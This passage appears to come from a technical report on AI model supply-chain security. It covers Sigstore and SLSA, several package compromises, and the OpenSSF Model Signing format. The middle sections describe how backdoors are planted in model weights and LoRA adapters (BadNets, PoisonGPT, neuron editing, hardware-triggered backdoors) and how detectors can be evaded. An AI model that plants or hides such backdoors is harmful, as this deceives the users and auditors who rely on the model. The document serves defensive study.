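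As with Notation's trusted identities, the engineers must specify whose signature they expect, because anyone with an email account can get a certificate from Fulcio. According to Kubernetes' documentation, Cosign 2.0 requires users to give both the expected identity and the provider that vouched for it.

### How the log proves that it contains an entry

Transparency logs such as Rekor use a hash tree. A log with four entries, whose digests are a, b, c and d, hashes a and b together to get p, c and d to get q, and p and q to get the root, which it signs. To prove that the third entry is in the log, it supplies d and p. The verifier, who already has c, hashes it with d to get q, hashes p with q, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows by one digest each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 digests. Altering or deleting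 an old entry would change the root.

A dishonest log operator could still sign two different roots and show one to the supplier and the other to the insurer. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses also sign the root, after checking that no earlier entries have been changed or removed since they last saw the log. Sigstore announced a redesigned log in late 2025, in *Rekor v2 GA*. Witnessing was not ready at launch, but Sigstore said it would build it into Rekor soon.

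### Compared with an organisation's own certificates

A company that signs with its own certificates, as Notation assumes, may have to guard a key for a year or more. One of the attacks that Torres-Arias and colleagues studied used a stolen Apple developer certificate to sign malware. A thief who copies a Sigstore key has at most ten minutes to use it, because verifiers reject any later timestamp. An attacker could instead take over the supplier's GitHub account, or find a way to run code in its workflow, and request new certificates until the supplier regains control. Revoking those certificates would achieve little because they expire within minutes, so the insurer would have to reject the bad images by digest or signing date.

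Rekor makes that kind of misuse easier to discover than it is with Notation. By default, Cosign rejects a signature that has no log entry, so the impostor has to leave a public record. The supplier can run rekor-monitor to watch for entries under its identity. If nobody is watching, the entry will go unnoticed, and even an alert comes only after the signature exists.

Public logging reduces privacy because each entry permanently records a digest and the signer's identity, which could be an employee's email address or the name of an internal repository. A laboratory might not want competitors to see when it signs an unreleased model. It can run its own private log, but then outsiders can't check the log for misuse. A signature made with the laboratory's own certificate is visible only to people who can reach the registry where it is stored.

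Working offline is harder to compare. Signing through Sigstore requires a connection to the identity provider, Fulcio, Rekor and a timestamp authority, whereas someone with a local key can sign on a disconnected machine. Sigstore advises publishers to keep the log's proof beside the artifact, so that a verifier who has the proof and the root keys doesn't have to contact Rekor, but the verifier still needs the signature. Kubernetes (2026) decided to serve all its image signatures from one Google Cloud region and acknowledged that verification would fail if that region went down, although people could still pull the images. A site with no internet connection would need its own copies of the signatures. Private certificates have a similar difficulty with revocation checks.

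With Sigstore, a volunteer who quantizes models at home only has to log in to sign a file. The insurer would learn which account signed it, but would still have to decide whether to trust that account.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for build provenance like that in the example statement. SLSA's *Build* track ranks builds by how difficult it would be to tamper with them or forge their provenance:

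| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | provenance exists | against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | against tampering after the build |
| 3 | the platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | against tampering during the build |

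The specification describes level 1 provenance, which may be unsigned, as "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, forging provenance takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. At level 3, it requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most adversaries' abilities. Stackable, a software company, reaches level 3 by having a separate trusted builder create and sign the provenance, so that a compromised build job can't forge it.

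These levels apply only to the build. A platform that compiles malicious source code can still produce level 3 provenance. SLSA dropped its rules on source code in version 1.0 to focus on builds, then restored them as a separate track in version 1.2.

### One summary for many builders

Kubernetes, the widely used system for running containers across many machines, has signed its images since version 1.24. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (October 2026) says that a signature shows that an image went through the official promotion process, in which a program called the promoter copies images to the public registry. The signature doesn't show who built the image or from what source.

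Projects could already attach signed SLSA provenance to answer that. But to check it, users had to know, for every project whose images they pulled, who built each image, which identity signed its provenance, which builder the provenance should name and which repository the code should come from. Kubernetes concedes that few people checked.

The promoter now does this checking when it publishes an image, and records the result in a signed verification summary. The user checks one signature from a known identity, then confirms the "PASSED" result and the SLSA level. SLSA's *Verification Summary* specification describes this as delegating a complex decision to a trusted party. The summary also lets a producer keep details of its build confidential, for example when naming a supplier would cause legal problems. Google Cloud publishes similar summaries for virtual machine images in its own Kubernetes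 service.

Users of these summaries depend on the promoter, because every summary could be wrong if it applied its rules carelessly or an intruder took it over. Kubernetes reduces that dependence by also attaching the original provenance to images its release process builds, so users can check it directly. For images from recent releases, the documented check requires only level 1, which on its own offers no protection from tampering. The promoter's signature protects the summary from later changes but doesn't strengthen the provenance behind it.

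### A genuine attestation on a malicious release

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for computer vision models. In December 2024, attackers got four malicious versions of it onto the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the releases installed a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

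Ultralytics used trusted publishing, in which PyPI checks a short-lived token before accepting uploads from a particular GitHub workflow. Fulcio relies on a similar token. PyPI had also just introduced attestations, which record the workflow that uploaded each file. They are narrower than SLSA provenance because they cover the upload, not the build.

Nesbitt (2026) explains in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* that one of Ultralytics' workflows ran code from changes outsiders had proposed, and let that code write to a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. The attackers planted files in the cache and the release workflow used them, so the attackers didn't need to steal a signing key. Ultralytics had fixed the underlying flaw that August, but reintroduced it ten days after publishing the warning.

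According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on 4 December at 20:51 UTC and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed on 5 December and stayed up for an hour. Both came from the project's real workflow and had valid attestations. Two days later the attackers used an old PyPI password token, which Ultralytics had never revoked, to upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, without attestations.

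Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, disagreed, according to the security company Socket. He pointed out that the compromised packages had valid attestations and blamed the project's build practices. Woodruff was right about the mechanism, because the attestations for the first two versions correctly stated that the Ultralytics release workflow had uploaded those files. They contained nothing about the cache, and a user who checked them would have had no reason to suspect the package.

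The attestations did help investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how staff used them and Sigstore's log to establish that the first releases had come through the workflow and not from a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or to have entered during the build, and a further search led to the cache. The later releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

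A more complete build record might have stopped the first releases. SLSA level 3 requires that one run cannot influence another, even within the same project, and the poisoned cache depended on such influence. Level 3 also requires protecting the signing secret, but that alone would have made no difference because nobody forged anything. An in-toto inspection like Datadog's, which unpacks a finished Python package and compares its files with the tagged source, would probably have found the added code too.

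PyPI advised projects to avoid shared caches when building releases and to revoke tokens they no longer use. Trusted publishing in general remains vulnerable to compromised workflows because the workflow's identity is itself the publishing credential, as Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*.

### The sceptic's question

Many developers doubt that signing is worth the effort, because they already download packages over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, and their projects have a lockfile that pins each package to a known digest. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) recalls hearing people ask four or five times in a month what a signature adds.

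He concedes that it adds almost nothing visible on an ordinary day. But he answers that a pinned digest shows only that the bytes haven't changed since the developer pinned them, and "can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". TLS likewise protects a file only on its way from the registry, so it doesn't reveal whether someone had already tampered with the file there. Signing and provenance tools are meant to limit the damage when an attacker controls part of the system, which their designers assume will happen one day.

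Nesbitt tests in-toto against known attacks. A maintainer of the compression tool xz put malicious code into the release archive that wasn't in the public source repository. A rule that the packaged files must match the tagged source would have exposed the difference. Attackers altered a script from the testing company Codecov in storage after the build had finished, and comparing digests between the two steps would have caught the change. The SolarWinds attack is harder to detect because the intruders controlled the build server and could have used its signing key, so detection would have required a second, independent build. The xz example also assumes that the malicious maintainer couldn't have signed a new layout without the rule.

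The Ultralytics attack supports part of his case. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version and didn't upgrade was safe without a signature. Someone who upgraded on the morning of 5 December would have pinned the malicious file, and every later comparison would have matched it. A signature check wouldn't have saved them either, because the file had a valid attestation. But an installer that required an attestation from the project's workflow would have rejected the two versions that the attackers uploaded with the old token. At the time, installation tools had not yet started making that check.

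## Attacks on model weights, loading code and software images

In 2017, years before anyone built a tool for signing models, three researchers at New York University showed that a model's weights could hide malicious behaviour. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's architecture, holds back some labelled images as a test, and accepts the finished weights Θ′ only if

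A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*,

where F_Θ′ is the trained network, D_valid the held-back images, A the accuracy and a* the customer's minimum. A dishonest trainer wants to pass this test while making the network misclassify any image that contains a secret mark, the trigger. Since none of the held-back images contains the trigger, a good score reveals nothing about how the network responds to it.

The trainer can't add a separate trigger detector because the customer would notice the changed architecture. Gu and colleagues instead added images with the trigger and a wrong label to the training data, so that ordinary training built the detector into the weights. One of their networks classified US traffic signs correctly but read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

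They then retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, much as a company might fine-tune a downloaded model. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. The insurer in the earlier example could therefore inherit a backdoor from the original laboratory's model, even if the company that fine-tuned it was honest.

Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained pre-trained networks. In the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time, they found a model whose published digest didn't match the file, and none of the comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

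### Files that run code when loaded

For several years, attackers could harm a model's users more easily by hiding commands in the model file than by training a backdoor. Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which can call functions. Legitimate files use these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can add a call that runs system commands. The commands run while the model is loading, before it has processed any input.

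Model hubs responded with scanners that look for dangerous function calls. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two that the hub's scanner had missed. Their pickle data was deliberately broken, and the scanner failed on it without flagging the files. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious ones near the start still ran before Python reached the damage.

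Hugging Face had released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is a JSON description of each tensor (an array of numbers), and the numbers follow it. A tiny model could have this header:

```json
{
  "layer1.weight": {
    "dtype": "F16",
    "shape": [2, 3],
    "data_offsets": [0, 12]
  }
}
```

The tensor has two rows of three two-byte numbers, so the data runs from byte 0 to byte 12. The loader copies those bytes into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Trail of Bits audited the library in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, still accepts pickle files, but since version 2.6 in January 2025 it has loaded only weights and a short list of harmless types by default.

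Safetensors protects a user who downloads a file from a stranger, which a signature can't do if the stranger signed the file. Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, or against Python code that a publisher supplies with them. Other formats also have weaknesses. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads.

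### Impostors and an insider

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French startup, showed that it could publish an altered model under a name close to that of a trusted laboratory. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named the wrong person as the first to walk on the Moon. It then uploaded the altered model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

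The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark of how well models recognise toxic text. Mithril, which was using the demonstration to promote its own provenance tool, presented this as evidence that benchmarks can't reveal such an edit. The result shows only that ToxiGen was the wrong benchmark, since a toxicity test is unlikely to catch a false claim about the Moon. The lookalike name is more instructive, because a user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the copy.

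A signature would have been less useful in a case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research project's model training. ByteDance said its commercial products were unaffected, and it rejected reports that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

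*Sentry* lists this case among the attacks that were possible because machine learning systems don't verify the authenticity of datasets and models. This explanation is only partly convincing, because regular checks would have exposed changes to a saved model but not interference with a running job, which happens before anything is signed.

In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could take over a trusted model's exact name instead of using a misspelled version. Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its author and title, such as "lab/model". If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again and create a model with the old title. Programs that still request "lab/model" will then get the new model.

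Transferred models have a similar weakness. When a publisher moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name. If the old account is deleted and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads at the old address takes precedence over the redirect. Programs that still use the old name would then load the stranger's files without any change to their own code.

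Unit 42 registered abandoned Hugging Face names that were still listed in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, uploaded models that ran code, and gained access to the machines that served them. Google responded by scanning for orphaned models every day. Unit 42 advised developers to request an exact version of a model by its commit identifier, which is a digest, or to keep a copy in storage they control. A signature would also expose the change of owner if the verifier tied it to a key or an account outside the hub, but not if the verifier accepted a signature from whoever owns the Hugging Face name.

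### Compromised software and images

The software that loads a model is vulnerable to the same confusion over names. In 2022, PyTorch's test versions, called nightly builds, depended on a package named torchtriton on PyTorch's own server. That December, someone registered a package with the same name on PyPI, and Python's installer downloaded that one instead. People who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received a program that collected files and system information. PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

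In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that many projects use to scan container images for vulnerabilities. On 19 March they published a malicious release. They also pointed most version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows to malicious code, which then ran in projects that requested the component by tag. Three days later, malicious Trivy images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 appeared on Docker Hub, although the source repository contained no such releases.

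One of the affected projects was LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models. Its maintainers believed that the attackers had stolen their publishing credentials through Trivy, which ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. On 24 March the attackers uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM that searched for passwords and cloud keys. LiteLLM is a valuable target because it often holds a company's keys to several AI services.

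LiteLLM's maintainers said that people who ran its official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. If the insurer's supplier had built an image that day and installed the latest LiteLLM, the image would have contained the malicious version. It would still have passed verification, as with Ultralytics, so the insurer or its supplier would have had to check LiteLLM separately.

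### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Since a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, researchers look for traces of one in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a backdoored model behaves normally almost all the time. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. The damage can go well beyond a wrong answer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let attackers run code through coding agents.

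*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner tries to draw those examples out. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings. It then collects recurring strings from the output and tests pieces of them as triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and change it sharply, while the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's words. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor.

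Other researchers study LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people share instead of a complete fine-tuned model. An adapter leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the adapter needs only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. That is still enough to hold a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that a small share of poisoned examples can plant one without harming the model's ordinary performance. A backdoor trained on one reference to an internet standard also responded to other references in the same series, but not to similarly formatted citations from other bodies, so testing a few typical citations could miss it.

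In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike presented a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA adapters before deployment, in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). According to Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the scanner first works out which words the adapter's changes push the model towards. If an adapter looks suspicious, the scanner then searches for a trigger by running the model and examining the probabilities of the next word.

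This order saves time because the slower search covers only some of the adapters, but the second stage never examines backdoors that the first one misses. If each stage caught 90% of the backdoors it examined, the two together would catch 81%. CrowdStrike sells security software, so independent tests of related methods are a useful check on how well backdoors can be detected from an adapter's weights.

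The most favourable result comes from Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They split the change BA into separate directions, each with a strength σ, and calculated statistics such as the share of the strongest one:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

Strengths of 3, 3 and 2 give E = 0.375, while strengths of 6, 1 and 1 give 0.75. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in fewer directions. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 20 such numbers per adapter. It correctly sorted all 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters held back for testing.

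The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 6%. The researchers made all the adapters themselves, using two kinds of trigger, and each model family needed its own classifier trained on hundreds of labelled examples. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did could try to spread the malicious change more evenly.

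Bulut's results for adapters were much worse. He wrote a script that compares a fine-tuned model with its base and lists the words that the changed weights affect most. A language model then reads this one-page summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
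|---|---|---|
| Complete fine-tuned models, weights only | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| LoRA adapters, weights only | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| LoRA adapters, after running the model | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The adapters altered only the model's attention components, so the half of Bulut's summary that covers a different component was empty. This failure shows that a scanner's results can depend heavily on which weights it reads, though it doesn't prove that CrowdStrike's first stage would fail too. Running the model for twelve short computations found most of the backdoors that the weight summary had missed. Even on complete models, the summary missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

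Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether attackers could evade methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base. Their best method, which compares weights, ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This isn't a detection rate, because they had to know that word in advance to score the result. Attackers could evade weight comparisons by reordering the network's internal units, which doesn't change what the model does. They could evade output comparisons by training the altered model to match the original on ordinary text. None of the methods withstood both. The comparisons also require a trustworthy copy of the base model, which a signature can help provide.

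In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor without any training, by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft's scanner might struggle with such a model because the model has memorised no poisoned training examples. AI agents built detectors that didn't need the original model for comparison, and these flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the others.

That false alarm rate would cause trouble on a public hub. Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face in *Ghost Hunt* with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Suppose nine of 9,000 such models contained a backdoor and the detector performed as well on them as it did in the study. It would find about eight of the nine and raise about 870 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would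 contain a backdoor.

The result of a scan on one machine may also not hold on another. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) uses those differences to make a backdoor that activates only on chosen hardware. An auditor who tested the model on other hardware would find it harmless, even though its digest would be the same.

### Which attacks a signature would have stopped

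The answers below assume that the genuine publisher signed its releases and that the user knew whose signature to expect and refused everything else.

| Point of alteration | Case | Would a signature have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by a supplier | Gu and colleagues' backdoored networks (2017) | No | The dishonest trainer is the expected publisher and would sign the backdoored weights. |
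| Training inside a company | ByteDance (2024) | No | The intern interfered with training before there was a finished model to sign. |
| Training of an adapter | Poisoned adapters in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests (2026) | No | The adapter's author plants the backdoor and then signs the file. |
| Creation of a model file | Malicious pickle files from unknown publishers (2024–2025) | No | The attacker is the publisher and can sign the malware. |
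| Editing of finished weights | Zeng and colleagues' edited neurons | Only if an outsider made the edit | An edit after signing changes the digest, but a publisher could edit the weights first and then sign them. |
| Upload under a lookalike name | PoisonGPT (2023) | Yes | Mithril couldn't sign as EleutherAI. |
| Reuse of an account name | Unit 42's test (2025) | Yes | The new owner of the name doesn't have the old owner's signing identity. |
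| Package index, same name | torchtriton (2022) | Yes | The impostor couldn't sign as PyTorch. |
| Package index, stolen credentials | LiteLLM (2026) | Probably | An upload password isn't enough to sign, but intruders in the build pipeline might also have obtained a signature. |
| Image registry | Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 (2026) | Probably | The images had no matching release, but the attackers had other stolen credentials and might have been able to sign. |
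| Hardware that runs the model | Eisenbarth's hardware-triggered backdoor (2026) | No | The weights are exactly those the publisher signed, and only their behaviour differs between machines. |

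## A signature format for models: OpenSSF Model Signing

Signatures could have stopped several of those attacks only if publishers had signed their models, and in 2023 almost none on Hugging Face did. The hub keeps each model in a git repository, which tracks changes, and lets publishers sign each set of changes with a GPG key, an older kind of signing key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any.

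Outsiders also had trouble checking the few signatures that existed. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, and the researchers found few of them elsewhere, so they had to rely on the "verified" marks on Hugging Face's site. Those marks don't protect against someone who controls the site.

### From an experiment to a specification

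OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all of a model's files together, and it comes with a free tool. It grew out of Sigstore's model-transparency project, whose code repository dates from August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Model Transparency*. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

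Version 1.0 of the tool came out on 4 April 2025. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues published *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, which presented the format as a standard in its own right so that other developers could write compatible tools. They thanked contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

Version 1.0 had a serious bug. When a check failed, the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and exited with the code for success. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have deployed an altered model. Sigstore's *Releases* lists the fix under version 1.0.1. The same update restored support for signatures in an experimental format from before 1.0, because production systems were already using them. Sigstore doesn't name those systems, but NVIDIA had started signing its models a month before 1.0.

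Version 1.1 added support for keys in hardware devices and for private Sigstore servers, and made error messages more informative. The current release, 1.1.1, came out on 10 October 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the package "alpha", although the project had described 1.0 as stable.

### From four files to one signature

Suppose the laboratory in the insurer's example releases a model with four files: 14.5 GB of weights, a configuration file, a chat template, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. An engineer runs one command on the folder to create a fifth file, model.sig.

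The tool first hashes the files, by default computing one SHA-256 digest for each. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, hashing is likely to be the slowest step. The engineer can choose to split very large files into 1 GB shards and hash them in parallel. The weights would then need 15 digests and the other files one each, so the list would have 18 entries instead of four. BLAKE3, a newer hash function that the tool also supports, already works in parallel and doesn't need shards.

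Next the tool writes the digests into an in-toto statement, the format for signed claims that build provenance also uses. For the four-file model, it might look like this, with invented digests and plain words in place of the web-style identifiers:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "lab-model",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c41d7e90..." }
    }
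  ],
  "predicateType": "model signature, version 1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github", ".gitignore"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "9a02b6f1..." },
      { "name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "27e8c05d..." },
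      { "name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e6613fa8..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "40bd92c7..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The list under "resources" is the manifest. The "serialization" field records how the engineer hashed the files, so that a verifier can repeat the process. The digest under "subject" represents the whole model, so other documents, such as SLSA provenance, can refer to it by a single value.

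The tool then signs the statement in a DSSE envelope and puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle. The bundle is a JSON file that also contains the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate and the proof from the transparency log. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the tool creates this bundle even for signers who don't use Sigstore's services. The statement is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone can decode it and read the list of files.

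The signature is stored in its own file, or "detached", so signing leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI considered storing signatures inside model files, but that would have required extending every model format separately. It also considered other formats for the manifest, including SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, and concluded that they do more than a model signature needs. CoSAI recommends OMS, but its recommendation is not independent, because Maruseac edited its paper and several other OMS developers contributed to it.

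Anyone who can alter a model in storage can probably also delete model.sig. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes OMS checks for models that run on Kubernetes and includes a strict mode for this reason. In strict mode, the system refuses to start a model if a digest doesn't match, the signature is missing, or the verifier crashes.

### Three ways to sign

The signer can use a Sigstore identity, a certificate chain or a bare key. The file list and bundle format stay the same, but the verifier needs different information for each method.

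| Method | What the signer uses | What the verifier supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | a login or an automated workflow's token | the expected identity and the provider that vouched for it |
| Certificate chain | a private key and certificates that link it to a root | the root certificate |
| Bare key | a private key | the matching public key |

Sigstore is the default signing method. A developer can sign by logging in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and a training pipeline on a service such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud can sign under its own identity. As with Cosign, the verifier must specify both the correct identity and the correct provider. In hsiangjenli's *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a model signed through GitHub fails verification if the user names Google as the provider.

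This is also the only method of the three that enters each signature in a public log. A thief who had taken over the laboratory's account could still sign an altered model and send it only to the insurer. The log would record the signature, but the altered model would pass verification. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that the log rules out attacks in which different people receive different versions, so that "any user would get the exact same model".

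With a certificate chain, the verifier supplies a root certificate they trust. Unlike a Notation trust policy, the example command Maruseac and colleagues published has no field for the signer's name. The insurer would therefore be safer with a root that only the laboratory uses.

A bare key is the simplest to set up, but it has no certificate, so the verifier has to get the public key from a trusted source other than the page that hosts the model. If the private key leaks, there is no certificate to revoke, so the publisher has to warn everyone who relies on the key.

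Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that signing works with default settings but verification doesn't, because no default would be sensible. The lack of a default is inconvenient, but it protects users from a model that an attacker has altered and re-signed with a new key.

### What happens when the files change

When the insurer's engineers verify the four-file model, the tool checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files on their disk as the statement specifies, and compares the results with the hashes in the statement. They can also tell it to ignore unsigned files, meaning any file in the folder that isn't in the manifest.

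| Change since signing | Default result | Result when ignoring unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds |
| Someone edits the chat template | fails | fails |
| Someone adds a fifth file | fails | succeeds |
| Someone deletes the tokenizer | fails | fails |
| Someone edits a chat template that the signer had excluded | succeeds | succeeds |

Red Hat's engineers demonstrated how the tool detects a deleted file, using Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM. They signed the model, verified it successfully, then deleted config.json and tried to verify it again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch". The message was misleading because the signature was still valid; the files no longer matched the signed list. Since version 1.1, the error also includes details of the cause.

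Verification can fail for users who download only one of the formats in a release, because the other files are missing. Separate digests would let them check just the files they load, but CoSAI also says that a signature is valid only if every component matches, and Red Hat's test shows that the tool applies this rule. A publisher of several formats could avoid the problem by putting each one in its own folder with its own signature.

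The option to ignore unsigned files, also new in version 1.1, is useful when other software has left harmless files in the folder. It is risky if the program that serves the model reads every file there. An attacker could, for example, add a Python file, and verification would still succeed because all four signed files were intact. The insurer could keep the option and avoid this risk by copying only the signed files to an empty folder and loading the model from there.

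The last row of the table covers files the signer chose to exclude. By default the tool excludes only git's own files, but a signer can add others. An example in Sigstore's documentation excludes the README. Since version 1.1, the signed statement has listed these exclusions, and the verifier's tool skips the same files automatically. If the laboratory excluded the chat template so that its staff could keep improving it, anyone else with access to the folder could change it too, and the signature would still verify. A verifier could guard against this by decoding the statement and rejecting any signature that excludes a file affecting the model's behaviour.

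Publishers might be tempted to make such exclusions. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that people on open model hubs rarely sign a whole release, because they treat templates and configuration files as code that they expect to keep changing. It also concludes that signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the template attack it describes. OMS provides that protection by default because it signs the whole folder.

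The tool stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file stored elsewhere), unless the user has allowed symbolic links.

In December 2025 a developer, ralphbean (2025), proposed also excluding signatures and other attestations stored beside the model by default. At present, adding a signed test report to the folder a year after release would make the original signature fail. Under the proposal, people could add such reports at any time, but the model's signature would no longer protect them, so each would need its own signature.

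### Why one manifest, and when to check it

CoSAI argues for a single signed manifest because it is convenient and keeps the files consistent. On consistency, Red Hat points out that when each file has its own signature, users can mix signed files that were never meant to work together. Suppose the laboratory releases version 2 of its model to correct a dangerous chat template. An attacker could combine the new weights with the old template, and each file's signature would still verify. With OMS, the combination would fail verification because neither version's manifest lists both files.

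OMS doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which the attacker serves all of version 1 with its original signature.

Red Hat also objects to signing a model as one large package, but some of its reasons are weak. It argues that checking such a signature means loading the whole model into memory, but a hash function can read a file in small pieces, and the OMS tool reads 1 MB at a time by default. It also complains that a small change to the package requires a new signature. OMS requires one too, though the digests of the unchanged files stay the same and nobody has to download those files again.

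CoSAI advises producers to sign early and consumers to verify just before use. It suggests that a consumer's policy could also contain rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files. OpenSSF adds that a team should verify a model before using it as an input to another, so the company that fine-tunes the laboratory's model should check it before training starts.

CoSAI wants hubs to verify signatures as well, and suggests they could reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files that the manifest doesn't list. It concedes this adds little for consumers who check signatures themselves. Hub checks would do more for the many who don't, provided the hub is honest and nobody has broken into it.

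HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, recommends scanning signed models too. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, points out that the SolarWinds malware had a valid signature. He adds that signing complements scanning, because a scan applies only to the files as they were at the time, and a later signature check can confirm that the model about to run is the one that passed the scan.

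This checking is a lot of work for model developers, so the OMS team wants to automate it. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the team describes a future in which a developer saves a model with the usual command and the training software signs it in the background.

### Three levels of maturity

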